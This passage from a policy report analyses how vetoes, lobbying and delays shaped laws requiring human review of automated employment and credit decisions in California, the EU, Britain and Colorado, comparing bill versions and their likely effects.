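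Newsom vetoed the bill on 13 October 2025 and gave three main objections. He thought it imposed "unfocused notification requirements" on businesses using even innocuous tools. He opposed its ban on using customer ratings as the main input to a system, because ratings could help employers reward good workers. He also wanted the state to see how well the new privacy rules dealt with dismissals before passing another law.

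In his last objection, Newsom used the narrowed privacy rules as an argument against Senate Bill 7. He had urged the agency in April to regulate less, and in October he cited its regulations as a reason to delay a law. By then the agency had excluded decisions with adequate human involvement. Senate Bill 7 would have covered those decisions whenever an employer relied mainly on the software.

### From Senate Bill 7 to Senate Bill 947

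McNerney introduced Senate Bill 947 on 2 February 2026. It had no advance notice requirement, but in other ways it was stricter than Senate Bill 7, which Newsom had vetoed. The Senate Committee on Labor, Public Employment and Retirement (2026) analysed the version of 26 March, which let workers sue and required an "independent investigation" whenever software helped with a disciplinary decision. Senate Bill 7, as passed, had included neither provision. The table compares these texts with the chaptered text of Senate Bill 947, the official version of the law Newsom signed.

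| Provision | Senate Bill 7 as passed | Senate Bill 947, March 2026 | Senate Bill 947 as signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advance notice to workers | 30 days before first use | None | None |
| Customer ratings | Not as the only or main input | Not as the only or main input | No specific limit |
| When a person must review | Employer relies primarily on the output | Output assists the decision | Employer relies primarily on the output |
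| What the reviewer must do | Review the output and any other relevant information | Investigate independently and gather supporting information | Corroborate the decision, if necessary from the system's own data |
| Output that the reviewer cannot corroborate | No rule | Employer may not use it | Employer may not use it |
| Data available on request | Copy of 12 months of data | Copy, plus supporting evidence and details of the system | Description of the data |
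| Workers protected | Employees and contractors | Employees and contractors | Employees |
| Lawsuits by workers | No | Yes | No |

At the hearing on 8 April, the coalition objected that the bill would require a full investigation whether software informed 1% or 99% of a decision. It pointed out that Senate Bill 7 had applied only where an employer "primarily relied" on the output. The coalition had its first success two weeks later. The Senate's privacy committee approved amendments on 20 April, and the 22 April version used that phrase, as the bill's successive versions on CalMatters show. The objection was fair, since few people would want an investigation every time a spreadsheet played a small part in a written warning. But neither bill defined "primarily", so employers had to judge for themselves how much they could rely on software before the rules applied.

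The ban on relying mainly on customer ratings lasted longer, even though Newsom had singled it out. The coalition said ratings could be an important sign of performance where supervisors are absent, and Uber and Lyft said they needed star ratings to maintain safety. The bill still included the ban when the Assembly Committee on Labor and Employment (2026) considered it on 10 June, but no longer did by 23 June. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described the ban's absence as "directly responding" to the veto message.

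McNerney removed private lawsuits from SB 947 in his own amendments of 16 June, according to LegiScan's *CA SB947* (2026). The coalition had objected that any mistake could expose even a small business to litigation, and the Business Software Alliance later thanked him for the change. But cities, counties and schools had made the same complaint, so it did not come only from businesses. The Senate Appropriations Committee had also warned that new cases would put pressure on court budgets, since operating a courtroom costs about $10,500 a day.

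The independent investigation was among the last provisions to be removed. It was in the bill on 23 June, and the California Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker* still described it after a committee vote on 30 June. The final version, which the Assembly amended on 21 August, instead requires the employer to have a person corroborate the decision. The reviewer may do this with "data that was collected or used to produce the ADS output" or with other relevant information, such as personnel files or witness interviews. The consultancy Employment Practices Solutions was therefore wrong to tell employers that the reviewer must use information from outside the system, which the law permits but does not require.

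On the same day, the Assembly replaced "worker" with "employee" throughout most of the bill and dropped the rules on deactivation (removing a gig worker from an app). The coalition, Uber and Lyft had all asked McNerney to exclude independent contractors. Employees also lost the right to a copy of their data and instead got a right to a "meaningful, objective description" of it.

Two changes to the rules on prediction attracted less attention. The March version banned employers from using software to predict workers' behaviour. The coalition objected that banks use such tools to detect fraud, including by staff. By June the ban applied only to predictions that an employer intended to use in employment decisions, and the final law omits it. The other change was to a rule that, in the June version, forbade employers to "predict or take" adverse action against workers for exercising their legal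 rights. The final law has "predict and take", which apparently allows an employer to use software to forecast who will join a union, as long as it does not then punish them.

Campaigners also gained from the new bill. Senate Bill 7 required a reviewer to look at other information but did not specify what should happen if that information contradicted the score. Under Senate Bill 947, an employer may not use an output that the reviewer cannot corroborate or finds inaccurate, incomplete or misleading. The final law also puts the burden of proof on the employer in many cases. The Assembly privacy committee proposed a narrower exemption for federal contractors, which covers only aircraft development, defence, national security and space work.

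### Whose objections shaped the final law

Newsom's veto best explains the loss of advance notice and the customer-ratings rule. He identified both in his veto message, and McNerney needed his signature. Business groups may have persuaded Newsom, but he does not credit them in the message, and their agreement with him is weak evidence that they persuaded him.

The veto explains the other changes less well. Senate Bill 7 covered contractors, and Newsom did not object to that. The bill he vetoed did not provide for private lawsuits or an independent investigation, so he could not have been objecting to those. His general complaint about "overly broad restrictions" might have encouraged McNerney to cut anything that looked broad, and Newsom's staff may have asked for changes in private. Still, the coalition had criticised each of these provisions in April, and by late August all of them had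 been removed or much weakened.

The changes to the bill match opponents' demands most closely on the "primarily" trigger, where the bill returned to wording that opponents had held up as a better model. Their demand on contractors was equally specific, but that change has another plausible explanation. A 2025 law lets rideshare drivers unionise and requires negotiations over deactivations and appeals, and Proposition 22, a ballot measure on app-based work, also provides for appeals. Legislators might reasonably have preferred to leave drivers to those arrangements. That would not explain why the bill also stopped protecting nurses who find shifts through apps, whom its sponsor had used as an example of workers managed by algorithm.

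The coalition identified some real drafting problems in its objections. The March version would have given a dismissed worker the evidence that corroborated the decision, which might have included confidential statements by colleagues. Legislators could protect these witnesses by letting employers withhold their names. The change that lets a reviewer rely on the system's own data does not protect them, so it looks more like a concession on cost and effort.

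How much the opponents won also depends on the starting point. They removed or weakened most of the provisions they disliked in the March version. But McNerney may have included some of those provisions expecting to trade them away, and the private lawsuits and independent investigation were not in the bill the legislature passed in 2025. Compared with that bill, the clearest losses for workers are advance notice, the limit on customer ratings, coverage of contractors, the copy of the worker's data and the duty to look beyond the system's output. The ban on using uncorroborated outputs is a gain for them.

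The timing of the changes is therefore strong evidence of business influence and their wording is fairly strong evidence, but the stated reasons are weak evidence. The committee analyses attribute one change to Newsom and give no reason for most of the others. McNerney had little incentive to publicize his concessions. His office announced that the bill would require human verification when employers use software to "assist" in dismissals, four months after the Senate had changed the requirement to apply when employers rely primarily on software.

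### The software industry's last objection

None of these amendments persuaded the coalition or the software industry to support the bill. On 25 August, four days after the final changes, the Business Software Alliance, whose members include Microsoft, OpenAI, Salesforce and Workday, wrote to McNerney to oppose the bill. It used the narrowed privacy rules as a reason not to pass a broader law.

The alliance argued that the difference between the two was "not an inadvertent gap". The CPPA had considered a test based on how much people relied on a system, and deliberately chosen one based on human involvement. Senate Bill 947 would bring back something close to the rejected test before anyone had seen how the adopted one worked. Businesses had until 1 January 2027 to comply with the privacy rules on significant decisions, and the bill would take effect only six months later.

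The agency's choice was deliberate, but it gives the legislature little guidance, because the agency had power only over privacy and a legislature can regulate employment directly. Business groups had stressed the agency's limited power when they asked it to narrow its draft. In 2025 CalChamber wanted the agency to leave wider questions to elected representatives. A year later the software alliance wanted those representatives to wait for the agency's rules. These are different organisations, so neither necessarily contradicted itself, but if both arguments were accepted, neither the agency nor the legislature would be free to regulate a decision in which a person relies heavily on a score.

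The alliance's complaint about overlapping laws is stronger. One dismissal could fall under the privacy rules, the state's employment discrimination rules and Senate Bill 947, each with its own definition of the software and of what a person must do. The existing rules still leave gaps. The discrimination rules cover software that merely "facilitates" a decision, but they forbid discrimination, not mistakes, so a score that was equally unreliable for everyone might satisfy them. The final law also exempts employers who give the notices it requires from similar notice requirements in most other state laws, though not in the privacy rules.

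The alliance was also right that an employer cannot easily tell when reliance becomes "primary". It preferred a narrower definition of the software and a clear threshold for when a system materially affects a decision. A threshold would help careful employers, but depending on where legislators set it, it could also exempt many of the cases the bill was meant to cover.

### A dismissal approved in 90 seconds

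Suppose warehouse software gives a picker a low productivity score and recommends dismissal, and a supervisor approves the recommendation 90 seconds later. She understands the score and has the authority to reject the recommendation, the picker is an employee, and the company is large enough to be covered by California's privacy law. None of the four texts sets a minimum time for review, so the outcome depends on what she did in those 90 seconds. The table compares a supervisor who only reads the recommendation with one who also opens the log of picked items that the software used to calculate the score.

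| Text | She reads only the recommendation | She also checks the log |
|---|---|---|
| Draft privacy rules | Covered: company must give notice and offer an opt-out or appeal | Covered, with the same duties |
| Final privacy rules | Covered: company must give notice and offer an opt-out or appeal | Probably not covered |
| Senate Bill 7 | Unlawful if other relevant information exists | Probably unlawful if she ignored other relevant information |
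| Senate Bill 947 | Unlawful | Probably lawful, with written notice afterwards |

The draft privacy rules would have applied in both cases because the score was a key factor. They would have required the employer to tell the picker about the system in advance and let her opt out or appeal, but they would not have stopped the dismissal or made the supervisor take longer.

The final privacy rules still apply if the supervisor looks only at the recommendation, because she has not analysed any other information. The Business Software Alliance is therefore right that the rules require more than a rubber stamp. Once she opens the log, the company can argue that she was involved and that the rules no longer apply. It is unclear whether the log counts as "other information", since it contains the figures behind the score, or whether a glance at it amounts to analysis. The company would decide first,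 and a picker who received no notice might never know there was anything to dispute.

Senate Bill 7 would have required the reviewer to compile and review other relevant information, "if any". A personnel file or a supervisor's evaluation would normally exist, so checking the log alone would probably not have been enough. The company would also have had to tell the picker about the software at least 30 days before first using it.

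Under Senate Bill 947, approving the recommendation without checking anything is unlawful. If the decision rested on the software alone, it breaks the ban on sole reliance. If the company argues that the supervisor contributed something, it still relied primarily on the output without having anyone corroborate it. But a supervisor who sees that the log and the score agree seems to have complied, and she could do that in 90 seconds. If a broken conveyor slowed the picker down, the log might record only the slow pace. The law forbids the company to use an output that the reviewer finds misleading, but nothing requires the supervisor to look beyond the log to find out whether it is.

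With her dismissal, the picker would get written notice that the company had relied primarily on software and that a person had corroborated the result. She could ask for a description of her data. If she suspected that the supervisor had checked nothing, she could complain to the labour commissioner but could not sue under the law herself. In an enforcement case, once the state proves that the employer used the software for a "disciplinary or deactivation decision", the employer has to show that it complied. That clause leaves out dismissals and keeps a term that legislators had deleted almost everywhere else. This looks like an editing mistake, but an employer's lawyer could use it.

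The civil penalty is $500 per violation. If a 15-minute review costs $12.50, an employer who considered only that penalty would save money by skipping reviews if the state caught fewer than one violation in 40. Courts can also award punitive damages and legal fees, which increases the risk. But only the labour commissioner or a public prosecutor can bring the case, and legislative staff expected annual costs in the millions of dollars for the Department of Industrial Relations, which houses the commissioner.

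## Automated decisions in European and British law

A California warehouse picker would already have some protection in Rotterdam, where Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that software makes alone. The article binds lenders, insurers and public agencies as well as employers. France had already limited automated decisions in its 1978 data protection law, and a 1995 EU directive required every member state to do the same.

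Because the rule is so old, the two sides have different roles than they do in California. European business groups have mostly supported a plan to loosen an existing law, and campaigners have defended the law.

### What Article 22 restricts

Article 22 gives people "the right not to be subject to" a decision based solely on automated processing, if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. It does not stop a streaming service from letting software choose which films to recommend, because the choice has little effect on the viewer. It also does not apply to a mortgage refusal if a bank manager genuinely made the decision, even though the refusal seriously affects the applicant.

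In guidelines first issued in 2017, European data protection authorities count human involvement only if the reviewer considers the relevant data and has the authority and competence to change the decision. They rejected a literal reading of "solely", which would let a firm escape the rule by having an employee click "approve". The Amsterdam Court of Appeal took a similar view in April 2023, after Uber had shut drivers out of its app for suspected fraud. Uber argued that its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found the staff's role little more than symbolic and treated the decisions as automated.

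A decision has legal effects if it changes someone's rights, for example by ending a contract or withdrawing a state benefit. The phrase "similarly significant" is vaguer. The GDPR's recitals, which guide interpretation but are not binding on their own, give as examples automatically refusing an online credit application and recruiting online without human involvement. Dismissing a worker clearly qualifies, but assigning a less convenient shift may not.

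The rule has three exceptions. A firm may fully automate a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the firm must still let people obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must itself contain safeguards. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data, such as data on health or religion.

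The contract exception probably matters most to business, since laws that authorise automated decisions tend to be narrow and employees are hardly free to refuse when an employer asks for their consent. In their guidelines, the authorities interpret "necessary" strictly, so a firm does not qualify if a less intrusive method would achieve the same purpose. They accept that an employer with tens of thousands of applications for one job may need software to shortlist candidates. A lender with twenty applications a day would find it much harder to explain why a loan officer could not read them.

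### Credit scores and the SCHUFA ruling

SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit agency, sells lenders a score that estimates how likely somebody is to repay. After a lender refused one applicant a loan, the applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA explained its method only in general terms, treating the details as a trade secret. It also said that it made no decisions, because its customers decided whom to lend to.

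On 7 December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding about a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that banks refused a consumer loan in almost all cases where the score was too low. The judges reasoned that counting only the lender's final step would leave a gap in people's legal protection. The agency would have no obligations to them because it had not made the decision, and the lender often could not explain a score that somebody else had calculated.

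The Court also treated Article 22 as a prohibition in principle. A firm that automates a significant decision therefore breaks the law unless an exception applies, even if the person affected never invokes their right.

Under this approach, a score's influence on the outcome matters more than whether a person formally had the last word. California's privacy agency began with a similar test and later dropped it. The Court did not define how strongly a lender must rely on a score to meet this test, and its ruling concerned a score bought from another company. If an employer produces its own score and a manager considers it, the dispute is more likely to be about whether the manager's involvement was real.

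In February 2025 the Court made the rule easier to use. A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian a contract worth €10 a month after an automated credit check. The judges held that people in this position are entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the system used their data. Without one, a person contesting a refusal has to guess the reason for it.

### The Commission's two changes

On 19 November 2025 the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed the Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments meant to simplify the EU's data rules and make its companies more competitive. The Commission said it did not intend to weaken protections. Its proposal would have changed Article 22 in two ways, both shown in the marked-up draft in the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026).

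The first change was structural. The new article replaced people's right not to be subject to automated decisions with a list of cases in which a significant decision "may be based solely on automated processing". EDRi objected to this move away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, likewise argued that current law contained a general ban and that the Commission would make it easier to get around.

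By itself, the new structure would have allowed and forbidden the same decisions as the old one, because the Commission kept the three exceptions and wrote that automation was permitted "only where" one of them applied. The change could still have mattered in court. The SCHUFA ruling relied on the old wording, and judges might have taken the removal of the word "right" as a sign that legislators wanted a more permissive rule.

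The second change would have had more direct consequences. It would have allowed an automated decision to count as necessary for a contract "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise". The lender with twenty applications a day would no longer have had to explain why a loan officer could not read them, though it would still have owed rejected applicants human intervention if they asked for it. Many firms could therefore have replaced human decisions with automated ones that a person reviewed only on request.

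Supporters of the change can fairly reply that the strict reading of "necessary" is unworkable. A person could in principle make almost any decision about a loan or an insurance policy, so if that possibility rules out necessity, the contract exception hardly exists. But legislators could have addressed this by specifying when volume or speed justifies automation, without telling firms that the availability of a human alternative is irrelevant.

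### What the Council restored

The proposal then went to the Council of the EU, where national governments negotiate. SCL's *EDPB and EDPS issue opinion on Digital Omnibus* (2026) reports that the EU's data protection authorities adopted a joint opinion on 11 February 2026 that raised serious concerns about parts of the GDPR reform. Nine days later Cyprus, which chaired the Council's meetings, circulated a first compromise. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed the apparent removal of the changes to Article 22's structure.

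The presidency explained in a note of 17 April, the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), that its second compromise preserved the prohibition and the "rights-based nature" of Article 22 at the request of "several delegations". But the presidency also put the Commission's interpretation of contract necessity into recital 38. Under that recital in the draft mandate of 22 June, the fact that a human could also make a decision does not prevent a firm from automating it.

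Both sides have made this compromise sound more one-sided than it is. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*, written after the first draft, treated the proposal to weaken Article 22 as gone. On the other side, Barczentewicz (2026) complained in *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* that the Commission's "most useful clarification" had survived only in a recital. He writes for the International Center for Law & Economics, a research group that wants looser privacy rules.

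A recital cannot override an article, but courts use recitals to interpret unclear words, and "necessary" is unclear. Recital 38 would not contradict the article, so a lender could cite it with a good chance of success. The defenders of Article 22 got its wording restored, but business may have kept much of the practical gain. How much it kept depends on whether judges give more weight to the recital or to the Court's view that the article is a prohibition.

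Barczentewicz also objects that the compromise makes the European Data Protection Board, the joint body of national regulators, responsible for specifying when firms may make decisions based on profiling. The Board already has that task under the current GDPR. The draft only changes a reference from the second paragraph of Article 22 to the first, because the Council merged the two paragraphs.

The June draft leaves the right to human intervention unchanged. Its new exemption would let a small trader with simple data skip some privacy notices, but not if the trader makes automated decisions covered by Article 22.

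### The October mandate and the Parliament

Business groups disliked the direction of the talks. In the *Joint Industry Statement*, the Business Software Alliance (BSA) and other associations warned governments not to undermine the ambition of the package. FEDMA's *Keep the Digital Omnibus true to its promise* (24 June 2026) urged the Council to "take the time needed to get the file right" and not to sacrifice competitiveness for speed.

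The Council postponed its decision within days. Germany, the Czech Republic, Italy, Poland, Sweden, Denmark, Portugal and Austria had asked for more time, according to AAVIT's *Digital Omnibus* (2026). AAVIT, a Czech association that had joined more than 30 others in an appeal to the Council, welcomed the delay.

Ireland took over the Council presidency in July. Rijo (2026) reports in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* that ambassadors considered Ireland's text on 7 October without adopting it, and agreed a negotiating mandate on 21 October. Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against.

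The June wording of Article 22 probably survived into this mandate, document 14756/26. In the last round of talks, governments strengthened the protection of trade secrets and asked the Commission to report on whether the GDPR's duties are proportionate for small companies. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* lists the Council's positions on personal data, AI training, cookies and incident reporting, but no new position on automated decisions. This evidence is indirect, and even a small edit to recital 38 could matter, so the June draft is only a guide to the Council's agreed text.

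The law has not changed yet. The Council can start negotiating only when the European Parliament has a position, which Rudl expects in February 2027. Two committees published a joint draft report in June 2026. MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026) says the report largely keeps the safeguards on automated decisions that the civil liberties committee had proposed in an earlier draft.

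The full Parliament may not agree. Rijo reports that members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments, and that the privacy group noyb judged that 248 of those from the European People's Party, the largest group in Parliament, would weaken privacy. Negotiators could remove Recital 38 or restore the Commission's original clause to the article. National leaders had asked for a deal on every simplification package by the end of 2026, but this one will not be agreed by then.

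### How far lobbying explains the result

The evidence about Article 22 is thin for the early stages of the process and better for the later ones, judged by the tests of influence applied to California.

Before proposing the package, the Commission invited evidence from 16 September to 14 October 2025. According to the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*, the Commission asked about data-sharing rules, cookies, cyber incident reporting, the AI Act and electronic identity. It did not ask about automated decisions, yet it proposed a rewritten Article 22 36 days after the consultation closed. Someone may have requested the change in a meeting or an unsolicited submission, or officials may have wanted to settle the dispute over "necessary" themselves.

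The EU's transparency register records what organisations declare they spend on lobbying, and the Commission publishes lists of senior officials' meetings, but neither source normally shows who requested a particular clause. Members of the European Parliament raised the possible influence of American technology companies at a hearing covered in IAPP's *European Parliament LIBE hearing tackles Digital Omnibus skepticism*. In Transparency International EU's *Call to withdraw European Parliament’s Digital Omnibus rapporteur appointment*, campaigners asked the Parliament to replace Aura Salla, a former Meta lobbyist, as the industry committee's negotiator because of the risk of conflicts of interest. These are reasons to look closely at the drafting, but they don't show that a company wrote the change to Article 22.

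The presidency attributed the Council's retreat on Article 22 only to the demands of several governments, which it did not name. EDRi saw the retreat as proof that policymakers were listening to civil society, academics and data protection authorities. That may be right, because governments form their views partly from such advice. The link between advice and outcome is clearer in another part of the package, where the data protection authorities asked for the deletion of a clause and the Council deleted it. The clause would have let the Commission set criteria for pseudonymised data, in which codes replace names.

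Governments had until 18 March to send written comments between the first and second compromises. The Council of the EU files such comments under each country's name, as in *Consultation on Omnibus VII (GDPR/P2B/ePrivacy) Digital rules* (2026). Researchers could compare these comments with earlier submissions from campaigners and companies to see which government defended Article 22 and whose arguments it repeated.

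The case that business influenced the postponement in June is stronger, since the associations asked for time and got it within a week. But ambassadors had already discussed their doubts on 8 June, more than two weeks before the statement. They were worried about trade secrets, the lack of an impact assessment for new cookie rules, and national systems for reporting incidents. The statement may have strengthened the position of governments that already wanted to wait, but it is much less likely to have given them the idea.

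Business may also have cared more about other parts of the package. Barczentewicz recalls that his organisation's four main arguments to the Commission in March concerned the definition of personal data, AI training, cookies and enforcement, not Article 22. A lobby that wants many changes will usually give up the less valuable ones first, so losing this change does not prove that it was weak.

The Commission proposed changing the cookie rules so that people could set their tracking preferences once, in the browser, an idea privacy groups liked. Rudl reports that Germany and France opposed it, warning of harm to the European economy, and that the Council rejected it. The existing cookie rules suited the companies that depend on tracking, while the existing Article 22 suited the campaigners. In both cases governments kept the existing structure and made small changes to it. This fits the theory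 that defending a rule is easier than changing it, whichever side is defending.

### Human oversight in the AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act of 2024 also requires companies that build "high-risk" systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk uses include hiring and dismissal, credit scoring, and decisions about public benefits. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for faults, interpret its output and stay alert to automation bias. They must also be able to disregard or reverse an output and to stop the system. A separate article requires the employer or bank that uses the system to assign this work to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

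Article 14 does not normally require a person to decide individual cases. A bank could let software refuse thousands of loans a day and still comply, as long as a trained employee monitored the system and could intervene. Article 22 would determine whether the bank could automate the refusals at all. Article 14 is better suited to catching a system that goes wrong across many cases, and Article 22 to protecting an individual applicant.

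Article 14 sets a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Legislators allowed exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum where the requirement is considered disproportionate under EU or national law, and these exceptions cover the hurried border guards Wagner described.

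Industry associations pressed for a narrower definition of high-risk systems while the Act was under negotiation, and the final law has one. The Commission's 2021 draft covered all software built for the listed purposes. The final text excludes systems that only do preparatory work for a human assessment or perform a narrow procedural task, unless they profile people. This reduced the reach of Article 14 without weakening its wording. Business wanted this result, but many governments and members of parliament also thought the first draft covered trivial tools, so the result alone is weak evidence of industry influence.

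The oversight duty was due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a second package, the AI omnibus, which would have tied the start to the availability of technical standards, with a final deadline in case they were late. On 7 May 2026 negotiators agreed on fixed dates instead. The duties now begin on 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes*. These are delays of 16 months and one year. Digital Policy Alert dates the omnibus's entry into force to 27 July 2026, six days before the original 2 August deadline.

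Lobbying is easier to trace here than in Article 22. The sporting goods federation FESI had told the Parliament's negotiators that it wanted fixed dates, and the European Outdoor Group's *Publication of the IMCO-LIBE draft report and amendments on the AI Omnibus* records that the negotiators proposed them. But the dates were the Commission's own final deadlines, and the standards really were late. FESI can plausibly claim some influence over the choice of fixed dates, but not over the decision to delay.

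The delay could have lasting effects because the AI Act mostly exempts high-risk systems already on the market when its duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly. A hiring tool first sold in 2027 could therefore be exempt from Article 14 as long as its design stays much the same, although Article 22 would still apply to employers who use it to make decisions without human involvement.

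### Britain's looser rule

Britain kept the GDPR, including Article 22, when it left the EU. In 2021 a taskforce of three Conservative MPs, which Prime Minister Boris Johnson had asked to find regulations worth changing, recommended removing the article. It argued that the duty to offer human review made routine automation costly and impractical. As a less radical alternative, it suggested permitting automated decisions without human review.

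The government consulted on removing the article that autumn. Most respondents opposed removal, and in June 2022 ministers said they would rewrite the article and keep its safeguards. Their bill ran out of time before the 2024 election. The new Labour government revived the main changes in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, and the provisions on automated decisions took effect on 5 February 2026.

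The Act replaces Article 22 with a general permission. A British lender no longer needs to show that automation is necessary for a contract, and may usually rely on any ordinary legal ground for using personal data, such as its legitimate interests. The old restrictions largely remain for decisions that use sensitive data.

A firm that automates a significant decision must tell the person affected and let her make her case, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The Act counts a decision as automated if no person had "meaningful" involvement in it. Ministers may make regulations on what counts as meaningful, so a future government could widen or narrow the rule without a new Act.

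The table sets the British law beside the European texts.

| | GDPR now | Commission's proposal | Council draft, June 2026 | British law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May software make a significant decision alone? | Only under three exceptions | Only under three exceptions | Only under three exceptions | Usually, except with sensitive data |
| Does the contract exception apply if a person could also decide? | Doubtful | Yes, in the article | Yes, in a recital | No exception needed |
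| When can people demand human intervention? | Under the contract and consent exceptions | Same | Same | After any significant automated decision |

The last row shows a small gain for British residents. In the EU, a national law that authorises automated decisions may provide safeguards other than human intervention, while the British duty to offer human intervention generally applies whatever the legal ground. But the main effect of the Act is to shift human involvement from making decisions to handling complaints about them. If a lender in Leeds wrongly refuses 100 people and five object, a person reviews only those five cases. A competitor in Lyon would have to justify automating such decisions before making any of them.

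### Why Britain changed the law first

A British government with a majority in the House of Commons can normally pass its bills. The Conservatives and Labour both wanted looser data rules to help economic growth, so a change of government delayed the reform without stopping it. British campaigners therefore had to persuade a government that had already decided to loosen the rules. In the EU, the Commission's proposal needs the approval of most governments and of the Parliament. If either refuses, the existing Article 22 stays, so European campaigners need to win over only one of the two.

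The courts also influenced the outcome. The SCHUFA ruling came after Britain had left the EU, so it does not bind British judges, and Parliament was free to write a more permissive rule. EU legislators can change the GDPR too, but the Court had given the GDPR's defenders a settled reading of Article 22 as a prohibition. Barczentewicz acknowledges that the Council preserved this approach by returning to the old wording.

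The responses to the consultation are one likely reason Britain kept human intervention. Trade is another, because companies can send personal data freely from the EU to Britain only while the Commission considers British protection essentially equivalent to the EU's. Abolishing the safeguards would have put that finding at risk. The Commission renewed it in December 2025, after the Act had passed.

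The British record supports a more specific claim about influence than the European record does. The taskforce published its demand and its fallback four years before the Act, and Parliament adopted half of the fallback: it permitted automated decisions but kept human review. Because the taskforce consisted of politicians, its report is good evidence of the reform's political origins but weaker evidence that any particular company obtained it.

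## Vetoes, postponement and federal pre-emption in the United States

In May 2024 Colorado passed a law that would have let people appeal to a human when software helped turn them down for a job, a loan or a home. The legislature postponed the law, then replaced it less than seven weeks before it was due to start.

Opponents can stop or delay a rule without changing its wording. A governor can veto a bill, and a legislature can postpone a law it has already passed. Congress can pre-empt state laws, which means barring states from making or enforcing them. Companies can also spend money on elections to influence who makes these decisions.

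### Colorado's postponed right of appeal

The Colorado AI Act of 2024 covered AI systems that were a substantial factor in decisions about jobs, housing, lending, insurance, health care and similar matters. A company that decided against someone had to give its main reasons, let the person correct wrong data, and offer an appeal, with human review where technically feasible. Companies also had to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, such as a hiring tool unlawfully marking down older applicants.

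Governor Jared Polis had doubts about the Act when he signed it and called for revisions before it took effect, according to The National Law Review. In May 2025 the Senate majority leader, Robert Rodriguez, introduced a bill to narrow it. Pluribus News' *AI regulation faces mounting hurdles* reported that the changes did not go far enough for many in the technology sector, and that the bill died in the last hours of the session. Polis and other leading officials then tried and failed to delay the Act until January 2027.

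The Act was already law, so this time its supporters were defending the status quo, and opponents needed a majority to change anything. The opponents won a shorter delay at a special session in August 2025, which moved the start date from 1 February to 30 June 2026. Elon Musk's xAI later challenged the Act in federal court. Attorney General Phil Weiser confirmed that he would not enforce the Act that summer while its replacement was pending, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*.

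Polis signed the replacement, Senate Bill 26-189, on 14 May 2026. On 8 June, Tech Times' *Colorado's AI Law Takes Effect June 30* (2026) still told readers they would soon have the old law's right of appeal.

| | 2024 Act | 2026 law |
|---|---|---|
| Software covered | "High-risk" AI that was a substantial factor in a decision | Technology that materially influences a decision |
| Explanation of an adverse decision | Yes | Yes, within 30 days |
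| Correction of personal data | Yes | Yes |
| Human review | On appeal, where technically feasible | On request, in some cases |
| Duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination | Yes | No |
| Lawsuits by individuals | No | No |
| Start date | 1 February 2026, then 30 June 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

The right to human review therefore survived on paper. *科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見 聚焦自動化決策技術責任* (葉, 2026) reports that a company must tell a rejected applicant what part the software played and how to request "meaningful" human review and reconsideration. Until 2030, a company that breaks the law has 60 days to fix the violation, unless it was knowing or repeated. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* objects that many of the industries most likely to use such software are exempt.

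The largest loss was the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) confirms that the new law removed it. That duty could have caught problems that people miss when they review cases one at a time, such as the bias in Wilson and colleagues' hiring experiment.

### Who gained from the delay in Colorado

Business groups were not alone in wanting the Act changed. Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* describes several years of negotiation, in which technology companies warned that the Act would lead firms to avoid Colorado. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) says that a bipartisan legislative committee recommended the new law. It also mentions the Trump administration's efforts against state AI laws and the European agreement to delay the EU's AI Act. That agreement came only a week before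 Polis signed the new law, probably too late to influence the committee much.

Politicians bargained for two years to postpone the Act, and each postponement required a vote of the legislature and the governor's signature. The delay was much less work for companies, since they did not have to hear any appeals in the meantime, though their lawyers still had to prepare for a law that kept changing.

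The delay also prevented anyone from finding out how the Act worked. If the Act had started in February 2026, Colorado would by now have some evidence of how many people appealed, what reviews cost and how often reviewers changed the result. Similar bills had already failed in Georgia, Iowa, Maryland and New Mexico by May 2025, according to Pluribus News, and legislators who might try again still have no American example to learn from. This fits Bloomfield's point about opponents who stop precedents from accumulating, whether or not anyone in Colorado intended that effect.

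Business groups then asked for more time to comply with the new law. On 26 October 2026 the US Chamber of Commerce sent Colorado's attorney general its *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026). The chamber asked that duties begin at least twelve months after he published the final rules, or that he allow a grace period. At a minimum, it wanted staggered dates, with the "highest-impact obligations", such as meaningful human review, taking effect first.

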